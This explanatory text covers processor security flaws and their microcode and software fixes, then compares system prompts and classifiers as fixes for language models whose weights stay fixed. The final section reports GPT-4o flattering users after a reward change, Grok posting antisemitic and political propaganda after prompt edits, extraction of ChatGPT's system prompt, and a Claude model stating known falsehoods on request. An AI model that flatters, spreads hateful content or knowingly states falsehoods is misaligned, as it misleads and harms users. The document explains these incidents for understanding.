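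*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) describes a flaw in Intel Core processors from the sixth generation (Skylake) to the eleventh (Tiger Lake). Moghimi discovered the flaw, reported it to Intel in August 2022 and published it a year later. He took two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The attacker and the victim only have to share a processor core.

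Software would have struggled to stop this. The victim does not have to use gather, and as with Zenbleed, secrets pass through the vector registers during ordinary jobs, so programmers can't keep them out. Turning off the core's second thread would still expose the victim's data to the next program that ran on the same thread. A compiler could add an LFENCE barrier after every gather, but attackers who write their own machine code would leave it out.

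Intel's microcode update for Downfall stops later instructions from using the speculative results of a gather. Operating systems do not have to change. Microsoft tells Windows users to install the microcode and says they need to do nothing else. Daniel Sneddon, the Intel engineer who wrote the Linux patch for Downfall, called this the opposite of the normal arrangement, in which a microcode update adds a control and the operating system has to switch it on.

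The Linux patch lets an administrator see whether the protection is active and turn it off. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *GDS*, the microcode update adds two bits to a model-specific register. One disables the protection, and the other locks it on, so that the processor ignores any attempt to disable it until the next reset. Sneddon explains that some hardware security features, including Intel's protected areas of memory (SGX), are safe only if the protection stays on. The software that runs virtual machines must also deny customers access to the first bit. Otherwise a customer could turn off the protection, attack another customer on the same machine and turn it back on.

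Moghimi advises people not to opt out of the protection just because their own programs don't use gather, since an attacker's program can still use it. They would also gain very little, because the update slows only gather. People who run gather-heavy calculations have the most to gain from opting out, and some of them may trust every program on the machine. In September 2023, however, Microsoft removed its instructions for disabling the protection on Windows, and it says the option is no longer available.

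Intel told Moghimi that the Downfall microcode update could add up to 50% overhead to some workloads. In a statement in ServeTheHome's *Intel DOWNFALL Ultra-Scary AVX2 and AVX-512 Side channel Attack Discovered*, Intel said that most workloads lost no performance but that some "vectorization-heavy" ones might. According to Phoronix's *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*, the update can slow programs that hardly ever call the kernel, whereas many earlier defences mainly slowed programs that called it often.

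Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show* described the Phoronix results as better than Intel's forecast of 50% overhead. That depends on what Intel meant by overhead. If it meant extra running time, 50% would be a 33% drop in speed, which is smaller than the largest drop in the tests, 39%. Scientific and engineering calculations slowed the most. Moghimi links to a report that the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, added a workaround to avoid the slowdown, so people who can rebuild their programs may recover some of the speed.

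Without the update, the only alternative on Linux is to turn off AVX, the family of instructions that includes gather. Turning off only AVX2, the part that introduced gather, would be enough, but the processor has no separate switch for it. Sneddon, in *x86/speculation*, called turning off AVX "a *big* hammer". The processor still lists AVX among its features after the operating system disables it, so a program that checks the list but not the operating system's setting will try to use AVX and fail. Sneddon warned that such programs exist.

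### Microarchitectural data sampling

Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) is a family of flaws in Intel processors that became public in 2019. It includes Fallout, the leak through the store buffer. Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* describes similar leaks through the fill buffers, which hold data on its way between caches, and the load ports, which pass data from memory to the registers.

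These buffers can keep old values until new ones overwrite them, and the attacker samples them with a failing read, as in Fallout. The attacker has little control over which value the processor supplies, so an attack may involve collecting many samples and searching them for something useful.

Intel's remedy was to overwrite the buffers before an untrusted program could run. It added this function to VERW, an old instruction that checks whether a program may write to a given segment of memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) mitigation* describes VERW as "otherwise unused and obsolete". After the microcode update, VERW still performs its original check but also clears the buffers. Only the form that takes its input from memory is guaranteed to clear them.

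Suppose that the kernel has just read a file containing a password, and the next program to run is malicious:

1. The password has passed through the fill buffers, and part of it is still there.
2. The kernel restores the malicious program's registers and executes VERW. The microcode overwrites the buffers.
3. The kernel returns to user mode. The change of privilege also acts as a barrier, so the program's instructions cannot run ahead of the clearing.
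4. The program attempts its failing read and finds nothing from the password.

The update does nothing for step 2 unless the kernel executes VERW, so owners need both the microcode and an updated operating system. Software that runs virtual machines must also clear the buffers before it hands the processor to a customer. Leaving the timing to software lets the kernel skip the clearing when the buffers are known to hold no secrets. The updated processor clears the buffers without any instruction from software in two cases: when a program enters or leaves an area that SGX protects, and when the processor leaves the special mode that firmware uses.

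Reusing an old instruction also made the change easy to deploy. On a processor without the update, VERW wastes a few cycles and has no other effect. Inside a virtual machine, Linux may be unable to find out whether the physical processor has the update, so it executes VERW anyway in case the update is present.

Linux runs VERW as late as possible before returning to a program, but an interrupt that software cannot block may still arrive between VERW and the return. The kernel's developers left this gap open because such interrupts are rare, ordinary users have no known way to trigger them at the right moment, and an attack would need a large number of them.

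Intel also published sequences of ordinary instructions that overwrite the buffers on processors without the new VERW. The sequence depends on the processor, and on a core with two threads, one thread has to wait in a loop while the other runs it. Microcode therefore wasn't strictly necessary for MDS, but Intel preferred it.

### The limits of clearing buffers

Neither VERW nor the software sequences fully protect a core that runs two threads at once, which Intel calls hyper-threading. The threads share the fill buffers and load ports, so a malicious program on one thread can sample the other's data while the victim is still using it. The processor divides the store buffer between the threads, so data in it can cross over only when one thread goes to sleep or wakes up and the processor divides the buffer again. On chips with only the store buffer flaw, Linux therefore clears the buffers before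 a thread sleeps. Its documentation calls this precaution "a window dressing exercise" on chips with the other MDS flaws.

Intel suggested that the two threads of a core run only programs from the same security domain, such as one customer's. The operating system also has to coordinate the threads so that one doesn't handle kernel secrets while the other runs an untrusted program. This is complicated, and a thread may have to sit idle if there is no suitable program for it to run. Turning hyper-threading off is simplest, but Intel did not recommend it and said it would not protect against MDS by itself.

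Turning off hyper-threading can slow programs considerably. PC Gamer's *Intel posts benchmarks showing performance impact of new CPU flaws* reports that in Intel's tests, the graphics benchmark 3DMark lost 1% of its performance, while a server-side Java workload lost 19% on a Xeon Platinum 8180. VentureBeat's *Intel ZombieLoad flaw forces OS patches with up to 40% performance hits* reports that Apple measured losses of up to 40%. Apple's tests included multithreaded programs, which benefit most from hyper-threading, so that figure is a poor guide to how much VERW slows a processor.

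Phoronix's *A Look At The MDS Cost On Xeon, EPYC* measures the combined slowdown from all the defences, including those against Meltdown and Spectre. A server with two Xeon Gold 6138 processors lost 11% of its performance on average, or 15% with hyper-threading off. Newer Xeon Platinum 8280 chips, which have hardware fixes for Meltdown and MDS, lost 4%.

The Linux fix for a later Intel flaw also combined a microcode update with a kernel patch. The flaw leaks old register values from the kernel and affects Intel's Atom processors and the efficiency cores of some Core chips. Larabel (2024) tested the fix in *The Performance Impact Of Intel's Register File Data Sampling "RFDS" Mitigation*.

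### Branch Privilege Injection

Sometimes either microcode or software can fix a flaw. Software alone fixed Meltdown, through KPTI, but there was no microcode update to compare it with. Branch Privilege Injection, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in May 2025, allows a rough comparison of the two.

The attack breaks enhanced IBRS, which relies on the processor to tag each branch prediction with the privilege level of the code that produced it. *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, traces the flaw to the order in which this information reaches the predictor. The processor records a branch's destination slightly after the branch runs. If the attacker's program makes a system call before the destination is recorded, the processor may already be in kernel mode by then and may label the destination as the kernel's. The processor can then use that destination to predict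 a kernel branch.

The researchers reported the problem to Intel in September 2024, and Intel wrote a microcode update. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* includes a statement in which they confirmed that the update stopped the techniques they used to detect the flaw on Alder Lake, and reported a measured overhead of up to 2.7%. They also tested several software alternatives, with overheads from 1.6% on Coffee Lake Refresh to 8.3% on Rocket Lake.

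These figures come from different chips, so they don't show that microcode always has lower overhead. According to CyberInsider, the 8.3% came from combining retpoline with a control that stops returns from falling back on the indirect branch predictor. Retpoline also requires a kernel built for it, whereas the microcode update protects the existing kernel.

Intel said in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) that the update's effect on standard benchmarks was within the normal variation between runs. It objected that microbenchmarks, such as long runs of consecutive system calls, do not resemble real workloads. According to CyberInsider, the researchers measured their 2.7% slowdown with lmbench, a collection of such tests, so the two accounts are compatible. Most users would probably not notice the update.

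### Advisories from 2026

Vendors now publish security advisories in regular batches. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) counted 18 from Intel and seven from AMD in February, covering more than 80 vulnerabilities. Many were not in processors. Fifteen of AMD's were in graphics drivers, and several of Intel's were in utilities, network adapters and other firmware. SecurityWeek did not sort the processor flaws by the layer that fixed them, but other notices from 2026 identify that layer.

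In May 2026, Microsoft documented CVE-2025-54518, a flaw in some AMD processors (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). In a notice that Mondoo reproduces, Microsoft said that the fix required a Windows update and that the latest builds of Windows enabled it. The operating system therefore delivers the fix, but the fix itself could be a change to Windows code, a disable bit that Windows sets, or microcode that Windows loads.

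On 11 August, Intel (2026) published advisory SA-01428 on CVE-2025-35973. The flaw affects several recent designs, including Core Ultra chips and Xeon 6 servers, and Intel fixed it with microcode. Intel employees found it and rated it medium severity. An attacker needs privileged access to the machine to exploit it, and so might be able to remove a defence that exists only in the operating system. Intel also plans a "trusted computing base recovery", a process that lets outsiders verify that a machine's protected areas are running on corrected microcode. Customers who rely on such checks will therefore need more than the update.

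Intel's *Affected Processors* also lists a flaw called Zero-at-ret (CVE-2026-20917) on its Ice Lake and Rocket Lake chips. Intel labels the fix "MCU" (microcode update) for all of these chips.

### Flaws, layers and costs

The table compares these flaws with some of the earlier ones. The slowdowns were measured on different machines with different tests, and many are close to the worst case, so they are not a ranking of the flaws.

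| Flaw | Year | Layer used | Measured slowdown | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 2018 | Operating system | 3–5% on a MySQL benchmark; 25% on an application under a stress test | Gregg |
| Spectre and speculative store bypass | 2018 | Compilers, applications and the operating system, with new controls from microcode | 15–25% on a browser benchmark, for all the defences together | Behrens |
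| Microarchitectural data sampling | 2019 | Microcode that the operating system calls | 19% on server-side Java, with hyper-threading off | PC Gamer |
| Retbleed | 2022 | Operating system | 14% with the AMD patches; 39% with the Intel ones | Wikner and Razavi |
| Zenbleed | 2023 | Microcode, with a disable bit until the update arrived | 15% in some applications | Tom's Hardware |
| Downfall | 2023 | Microcode | Up to 39% | Tom's Hardware |
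| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Microcode | Up to 2.7% | HotHardware |
| CVE-2025-54518 (AMD) | 2026 | Windows update | No figure given | Mondoo |
| CVE-2025-35973 (Intel) | 2026 | Microcode | No figure given | Intel |
| Zero-at-ret (Intel) | 2026 | Microcode | No figure given | Intel |

Whether a fix is in microcode or software is a poor predictor of how much it slows programs. Downfall and Branch Privilege Injection both needed only microcode, but the worst measured slowdown for Downfall was about 14 times as large. The slowdown depends more on how often a program uses the part of the processor that the fix affects. A scientific program may execute the gather instruction in its innermost loop, while a database may spend much of its time entering and leaving the kernel.

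### Choosing a layer

Microcode is the most convenient place for a fix, because one update protects every program on the machine. A microcode fix can work if the faulty step passes through microcode. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) describes one such case. Microcode routines contain conditional branches, and the Intel chips studied sometimes mispredict them, which can leak data. This resembles the array-check form of Spectre, but the vulnerable branch is in the vendor's code, so the vendor can rewrite the routine in an update. Vulnerable branches in ordinary programs are left to those programs' developers.

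The condition is not strict, however. Branch prediction happens in hardwired circuits, yet a microcode update fixed Branch Privilege Injection. Microcode can evidently influence some circuits through internal controls, and outsiders often learn that such a control exists only when the vendor uses it. Public descriptions of the Downfall update likewise cover what it does but not how it works. No suitable control seems to have existed for Meltdown.

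Even if microcode can apply a fix, software may have to decide when. The Downfall update can act on every gather instruction, because a program never needs speculative data from a gather to work correctly. The buffers involved in MDS, however, have to hold data while a program is using it. They need clearing only when the processor switches to software that should not see that data, and the kernel is best placed to know when that happens.

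If microcode cannot fix a flaw, or the update has not arrived, a disable bit may help, but only if it disables little enough for users to tolerate. Zenbleed's bit apparently did, whereas the switch that disables AVX breaks some programs. Some owners may wait indefinitely for an update, because Intel may not assess a processor for new flaws once it has reached the end of its servicing life.

Software can also keep the secret out of the attacker's reach, as KPTI did for Meltdown. This approach would not have worked for Downfall or MDS, which leak data left in shared registers and buffers, and it does not generally work for Spectre, where the victim leaks its own data.

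The remaining option is to change the code that leaks, which depends on who can rebuild it. Linux developers could do this for Retbleed on AMD chips because they have the source code and regularly distribute new versions. The owner of an old compiled program has to rely on its supplier. In Downfall, the attacker's code is what needs changing, so rebuilding helps only where a trusted compiler processes that code first, as when a browser compiles programs from websites.

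The answers to these questions can differ within a single flaw. Indirect Target Selection, another weakness in Intel's branch prediction, has one CVE number but three entries in *Affected Processors*. Intel uses microcode for the entry that concerns IBPB, the command that clears branch predictions. It uses software for attacks from a virtual machine on its host, and for attacks through cBPF, which runs small filtering programs inside the Linux kernel. The owner of an affected Comet Lake desktop therefore needs both microcode and software updates to address all three.

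## How can the patches themselves fail?

Microcode updates and software fixes can contain mistakes. They can also be incomplete, as the Retbleed attack showed with retpoline. The mechanism that loads an update can be defective or insecure, and a correct update may arrive after the chip is already damaged.

### Intel's withdrawn Spectre microcode

Intel confirmed on 3 January 2018 that Meltdown and Spectre affected its processors. Within days it released microcode that added controls over indirect branches. Some customers reported that updated machines were restarting unexpectedly.

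Intel warned some customers before it warned the public. On 10 January it shared a confidential document with computer makers and large cloud providers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by MacDailyNews (2018). The document identified three issues in the new microcode, as *Intel asks some customers to delay security updates* (Sampath and Rai, 2018) also reported. It advised recipients to "delay additional deployments of these microcode updates", according to CIO Dive.

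After the newspaper published its story on the Thursday, Intel executive Navin Shenoy said in a statement that a few customers with Broadwell and Haswell processors had reported the restarts, and that end users should continue to apply the updates their suppliers recommended. One Intel partner objected that the public had received the microcode without the advice not to use it, according to inks' *Intel Warns Its Patches for Chip Flaws Are Buggy* (2018). Cloud providers could therefore weigh the risk of restarts against the risk of an attack, but home users did not know they had this choice.

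On 17 January, Intel said it had issued updates for 90% of the processors it had introduced in the previous five years. It also said the restarts affected some machines with Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge, Skylake and Kaby Lake chips.

On 22 January, Intel changed its public advice and asked everyone, including end users, to stop deploying the current versions of the updates, which had been in circulation for around two weeks. In the notice, reproduced in Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018), Intel said it had found the cause on Broadwell and Haswell. Intel warned in its next earnings report that the updates could cause "data loss or corruption", according to Fortune (2018).

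In a ticket for the Arch Linux operating system, Weber (2018), in *[intel-ucode] Problems on Haswell, Broadwell and KabyLake*, reported page faults, hangs and restarts. He added that the volunteers distributing the microcode could not fix it, but that withholding it in the meantime was also a problem.

*Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* describes Microsoft's emergency Windows update, which left the microcode in place and turned off only the defence against branch target injection. In Microsoft's tests this stopped the restarts, which suggests that they happened only when Windows used the new controls. The update exposed the affected machines to branch target injection again, but Microsoft knew of no such attacks on customers as of 25 January. Dell, HP and Lenovo instead planned to return their customers to earlier BIOS versions, according to CRN's *Intel Rolls Out Spectre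 Mitigations For Newer Processors To OEMs And Partners*.

Intel released the replacements one processor family at a time. Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2018), dated 8 February, lists the stage each replacement had reached. An update went through planning and early validation, then a beta that selected customers tested under a confidentiality agreement, and then production. For chips still awaiting a replacement, the document lists an older version to use in the meantime.

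The first replacements, for some Skylake chips, came out in early February. On 20 February, 29 days after the withdrawal, Shenoy (2018), in *Latest Intel Security news*, announced production versions for Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake and more Skylake chips. In March, Intel's chief executive said the company had released updates for every product launched in the past five years, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel Spectre Patch Rollout* (2018) reports. Those products included Haswell and Broadwell, so the last replacements came at most a little over two months after the withdrawal. Most owners then had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to put the new microcode into a firmware update.

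### AMD's untested patch memory

AMD's K7 chips had a defect in their update mechanism. The patch RAM was supposed to have a built-in self-test for faulty memory cells, but AMD had disabled the test on some versions, so a bad cell could go unnoticed and corrupt part of a patch.

AMD's revision guide for the Athlon model 4 (2002) lists an erratum with the workaround "Do not load a microcode patch." AMD could not assure reliable operation without testing the memory that holds the patch, though it did not say the memory was faulty. Many chips might have run a patch correctly, but neither AMD nor the owner could tell which ones.

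Chen and Ahn describe the defect as a problem with K7 processors in general, but AMD's own lists include fewer chips. On the model 4, it affected only revision A9. The four earlier revisions had a different erratum, a rare deadlock that stopped the processor completely and had no workaround. A9 fixed the deadlock but introduced the problem with the patch RAM. AMD planned to restore the self-test in a later revision, but in October 2003 its guide for the Athlon model 10 listed the same defect for the desktop, mobile and server versions, with no fix planned (AMD 2003).

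AMD therefore had to work around the model 10's other errata without microcode. One of them involved software prefetches, instructions that request data early and should never report an error. In rare circumstances, they reported a page fault. AMD suggested that operating systems check whether a prefetch had caused a fault and, if so, return to the program.

### How processors recognise a genuine update

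The processor needs to distinguish the vendor's updates from anyone else's, because an attacker who has taken over the kernel can try to load a malicious update. Chen and Ahn warned in 2014 that such an update could weaken cryptographic instructions and leave no evidence, because the patch RAM loses its contents at reset.

The AMD K8 and K10 chips that Koppe and colleagues studied checked microcode updates with only a simple checksum. AMD began to use strong cryptographic protection in 2011. Koppe and colleagues date Intel's signing of updates to 1995, but they may mean the encryption on the P6's updates. Chen and Ahn describe signature fields only in updates for later Intel designs, such as Atom, Nehalem and Sandy Bridge.

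To sign an update, the vendor uses a hash function to reduce it to a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a private key. The processor recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the signature covers only the fingerprint, the method is secure only if nobody can make a different update with the same fingerprint. A secure hash function makes such a forgery impractical, even for someone who knows how the function works.

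### EntrySign

EntrySign is a flaw in how AMD's Zen processors check the signatures on microcode updates. Five Google researchers found it, including Tavis Ormandy, who had discovered Zenbleed.

The processors calculated the fingerprint with CMAC, which is a message authentication code, not a hash function. A message authentication code combines a message with a secret key, so a recipient who shares the key can detect changes made by anyone without it. It does not guarantee that the recipient can detect changes made by someone who has the key.

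Every Zen processor needs the key to check an update, so an attacker who extracted it from one chip could use it against every other chip with the same key. The key in an old Zen 1 processor was already public, because it was the example key in the document in which NIST, the American standards agency, describes CMAC. AMD reused it until at least Zen 4, according to the researchers' account, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list. The researchers could therefore make updates that the processors accepted as AMD's own.

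To demonstrate this, they published an update that made RDRAND, an instruction that supplies random numbers, always return 4. The update also made RDRAND mark each result as invalid, so that correctly written programs would reject it.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator privileges on the physical machine, outside any virtual machine. On a home computer, someone with that much access can already read almost everything. The flaw matters more for cloud customers who use AMD's SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect a virtual machine even from the server's operator. A dishonest operator, or an intruder with the operator's privileges, could defeat that protection by loading a malicious update.

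Google's advisory and the messages on the Openwall list give the following dates:

- **25 September 2024:** Google reported the flaw to AMD.
- **17 December 2024:** AMD gave its customers a fix, on condition that they kept it confidential.
- **21 January 2025:** Ormandy pointed out that the motherboard maker ASUS had apparently leaked the fix by listing it among the changes in a new BIOS version. ASUS removed the mention within a day or two.
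- **3 February 2025:** Google and AMD made the flaw public, but Google withheld most of the technical details so that cloud customers had time to check their machines.
- **5 March 2025:** Google published the details and its tools.

Google's February advisory covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD later added Zen 5 to its list, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) describes server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

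### Why EntrySign needs a firmware update

AMD's fix makes the routine that checks updates use a secure hash function. The fix is itself a microcode update, and the original routine is in read-only memory, so the faulty check returns at every reset. If the operating system loaded the fix, an attacker who controlled the operating system could load a malicious update first.

The firmware therefore has to apply the fix before the operating system starts. AMD also updated the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load anything. Owners have to get this firmware from the maker of their computer or motherboard. Cloud customers can check for the fix themselves in SEV-SNP's report on the state of the server.

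Owners who skip the firmware update may also miss fixes for other flaws. Newer AMD microcode uses a new signature format, which a processor without the update cannot verify. On older Linux kernels, trying to load it may leave the machine running the outdated version from its BIOS. As a stopgap, AMD released a final set of compatible microcode on 27 October 2025. Linux 6.19 can detect a BIOS without the fix and load this set instead. The machine then keeps its earlier protections but can't receive later ones until the owner updates the BIOS.

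Linux 6.14 added its own check, which loads only AMD updates whose secure checksums it recognises. The check can reject a forged file in an update package, but it cannot stop an attacker who already controls the kernel. It also needed corrections. Ubuntu lists 13 related kernel changes between versions 6.14 and 6.19, including one that adds "some forgotten models" and two that fix how the check determines which microcode versions are affected.

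### Intel's voltage instability

In 2024, Intel found that physical wear had made some of its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors unstable. According to Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, a clock circuit in the main cores ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. This circuit distributes the regular signal that keeps the rest of the core in step. As it wears, the signal's timing shifts and the core needs a higher minimum voltage (Vmin) to work correctly. Intel calls the problem Vmin Shift Instability.

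A processor tells the motherboard what voltage to supply, and microcode helps to decide how much to request. Hannaford, an Intel employee, lists four causes of the wear, three of which involve microcode:

| Cause | Intel's remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's power guidance | Intel's recommended default settings |
| Microcode that let Core i9 chips keep running at higher speeds when they were hot | Microcode 0x125, June 2024 |
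| Microcode that requested high voltages too often and for too long | Microcode 0x129, August 2024 |
| Microcode and BIOS code that requested raised voltages, especially when the processor was idle or lightly loaded | Microcode 0x12B, September 2024, which includes the two earlier updates |

The 0x129 microcode update limits a processor's requests for more than 1.55 volts. Intel described it as a "preventative mitigation" for processors without symptoms, and said that the effects of high voltage could accumulate over time. The update cannot repair worn circuits, so it came too late for customers whose machines were already unstable. Intel told them to contact the computer's manufacturer or, if they had bought the processor separately, Intel support.

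Puget Systems, a computer builder, reported that Intel said its 0x12B microcode update addressed the root cause and should be the last update needed to prevent further degradation. Intel later released another update, 0x12F, after investigating a small number of reports about machines that ran for days under light load, but it did not change its account of the root cause.

Intel tested a Core i9-14900K and found no measurable difference in speed between microcode versions 0x12B and 0x125. Hannaford's figures do not include any earlier version, so they do not show whether 0x125 had already slowed the processor.

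### How an update reaches a machine

Most microcode updates pass through several companies. Intel or AMD writes the update, tests it and sends it to computer and motherboard makers. Each maker adds it to the BIOS of each of its models, tests the result and publishes it. The owner then has to find the right BIOS version and install it.

Chen and Ahn noted that users and system administrators rarely update the BIOS, which is why operating systems also deliver microcode updates. For example, Microsoft has published a Windows update containing Intel microcode for processors including the sixth, seventh and eighth Core generations. An owner who installs Windows updates automatically can receive it without knowing that microcode exists.

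The BIOS still matters when the operating system loads newer microcode. If the owner starts the machine from a disk with an older operating system that lacks the update, the processor may fall back on the BIOS version. Some fixes, including those for EntrySign and the voltage instability, work only through the BIOS.

The table gives some of the delays along the way.

| Fix | Interval | Length | Source |
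|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre microcode | Withdrawal to replacement for Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake | 29 days | Shenoy |
| Downfall | Report to publication | About a year | Moghimi |
| Zenbleed | Publication to planned updates for many AMD processors | 4 to 5 months | SBA Research |
| Voltage instability | Release of 0x12B to motherboard makers to new BIOS versions | Possibly "several weeks" | Hannaford |
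| EntrySign | Report to a fix for AMD's customers | 83 days | Openwall |
| EntrySign | Publication to updated packages for older Ubuntu releases | Over 14 months, and unfinished in April 2026 | Ubuntu |

These intervals end when a company released a fix or expected to. Many machines would have received the fix later, or not at all, because their owners still had to install it.

Ubuntu's long delay arose because the layers depend on each other. Its security team would not distribute AMD microcode newer than the July 2025 release to any version of Ubuntu until that version's kernel could detect an unrepaired BIOS. In April 2026 only Ubuntu 26.04 had both the new kernel and the new microcode. Releasing the microcode earlier could have left some machines with less protection than before.

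### Processors that receive no update

Manufacturers eventually stop issuing updates for old processors. On 2 April 2018, Intel abandoned plans to release Spectre microcode for several older families, including Penryn, Wolfdale, Yorkfield, Bloomfield and Gulftown. According to AIwire's *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown* (2018), Intel had made all of them between 2007 and 2011 except SoFIA, an Atom-based line it cancelled in 2016.

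Help Net Security's *Intel will not provide Spectre/Meltdown microcode updates for some processor families* reports that Intel said it made this decision after investigating the chips' design and what their microcode could do. Intel also cited a lower likelihood of exposure to the attacks. AIwire interpreted this to mean that the chips were either especially hard to protect or had too few users to justify the work. The first explanation could apply even if Intel had been willing to spend more, because the patch RAM and internal controls are fixed when the chip is made.

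Owners of these processors could still use defences that did not need new microcode, such as KPTI and, for software rebuilt to include it, retpoline. They could not use IBPB, the command that clears branch predictions, because it needs the new microcode or newer hardware. Programs that had not been rebuilt with retpoline therefore remained open to branch target injection from other programs on the same machine.

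## How do system prompts, classifiers and steering change a model whose weights stay fixed?

Owners of processors that got no new microcode could still change the software around the chip. Similarly, a company that runs a language model can leave the weights unchanged and rely on a system prompt, classifiers or steering. Many products use at least a system prompt and classifiers.

### How a system prompt works

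A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it processes all the text so far and calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(z) over all tokens. The software running the model then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

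The system prompt is the first part of the text the model processes. Markers show where it ends and the user's message begins, but the model uses the same weights for both. The prompt works by shifting the scores of the tokens that come after it.

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells the model to discuss only the bank's products, and a customer asks it to recommend a restaurant. Suppose also that without the prompt, the model would decline 20% of the time and recommend one 80% of the time. If the prompt raises the score for declining by 3 relative to the score for recommending, the odds of declining rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, from 1:4 to about 5:1. The model then declines about 83% of the time and still recommends a restaurant the other 17%.

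These numbers are invented, and a current model would probably follow this simple instruction much more reliably. But the formula never gives a token a probability of zero, so a prompt can make an answer very unlikely without ruling it out. The user's words also shift the scores and may shift them back. Developers try to limit this by training models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, but that priority is also a learned tendency.

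### OpenAI's stopgap for GPT-4o

An operator can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain or replace a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an example. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

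The prompt change could only be a stopgap, because OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It said the new prompt mitigated much of the harm, but published no measurements of the effect.

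The original system prompt may have contributed too. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. That message told the model to adapt to the user during the conversation, which could easily have amplified a tendency that came from training.

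Willison could compare the old and new prompts because someone had got ChatGPT to reveal them. The prompt is part of the text the model works from, so an operator can't count on it staying secret.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and small user trials looked good. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

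### Grok's prompt changes

A prompt change also caused problems for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and it began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies.

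The change to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised further checks on prompt edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing its system prompts. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

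The next incident followed changes that xAI made itself. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July, a separate update to the code that feeds the bot went live. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Its replies stopped the following evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

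xAI's apology, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, said that the update had been active for 16 hours. Outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model". The Decoder explains that an old instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it. xAI removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

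The company's claim about the model is true in a narrow sense, because the same weights had behaved differently a few days earlier. But a prompt can only bring out text that the weights can produce. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably also played a part. Deleting the instruction made such posts less likely, but the model could still write them.

### Prompts that wait for retraining

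Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses system prompts to cover weaknesses that it intends to fix in later training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with the models in June, describes worse responses than before to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and some shortcomings in child safety. Changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's chat website, largely dealt with both problems. Anthropic said it was working to address them in training for future models.

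Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions on claude.ai made these responses less common, but those instructions apply only there, so a company that builds its own product on Claude has to write its own prompt.

Making a model follow its system prompt more closely is not always an improvement, because the model will follow bad prompts more closely too. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent models with prompts asking it to state things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low.

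### Scores and thresholds

A classifier might score a request at 0.97 if it is almost certainly about making a weapon and at 0.02 if it is about a cake recipe. When a score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, the software refuses the request, cuts off the answer partway through, or reroutes the request to a different model. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones.

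Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It misses five harmful requests and stops the other 95, along with about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it stops are harmful.

If the operator reduced the false alarm rate to 0.05% without missing more harmful requests, the classifier would stop only about 500 of every million harmless requests, and about 16% of the requests it stopped would be harmful. Because harmful requests are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines how often ordinary users encounter the safeguard.

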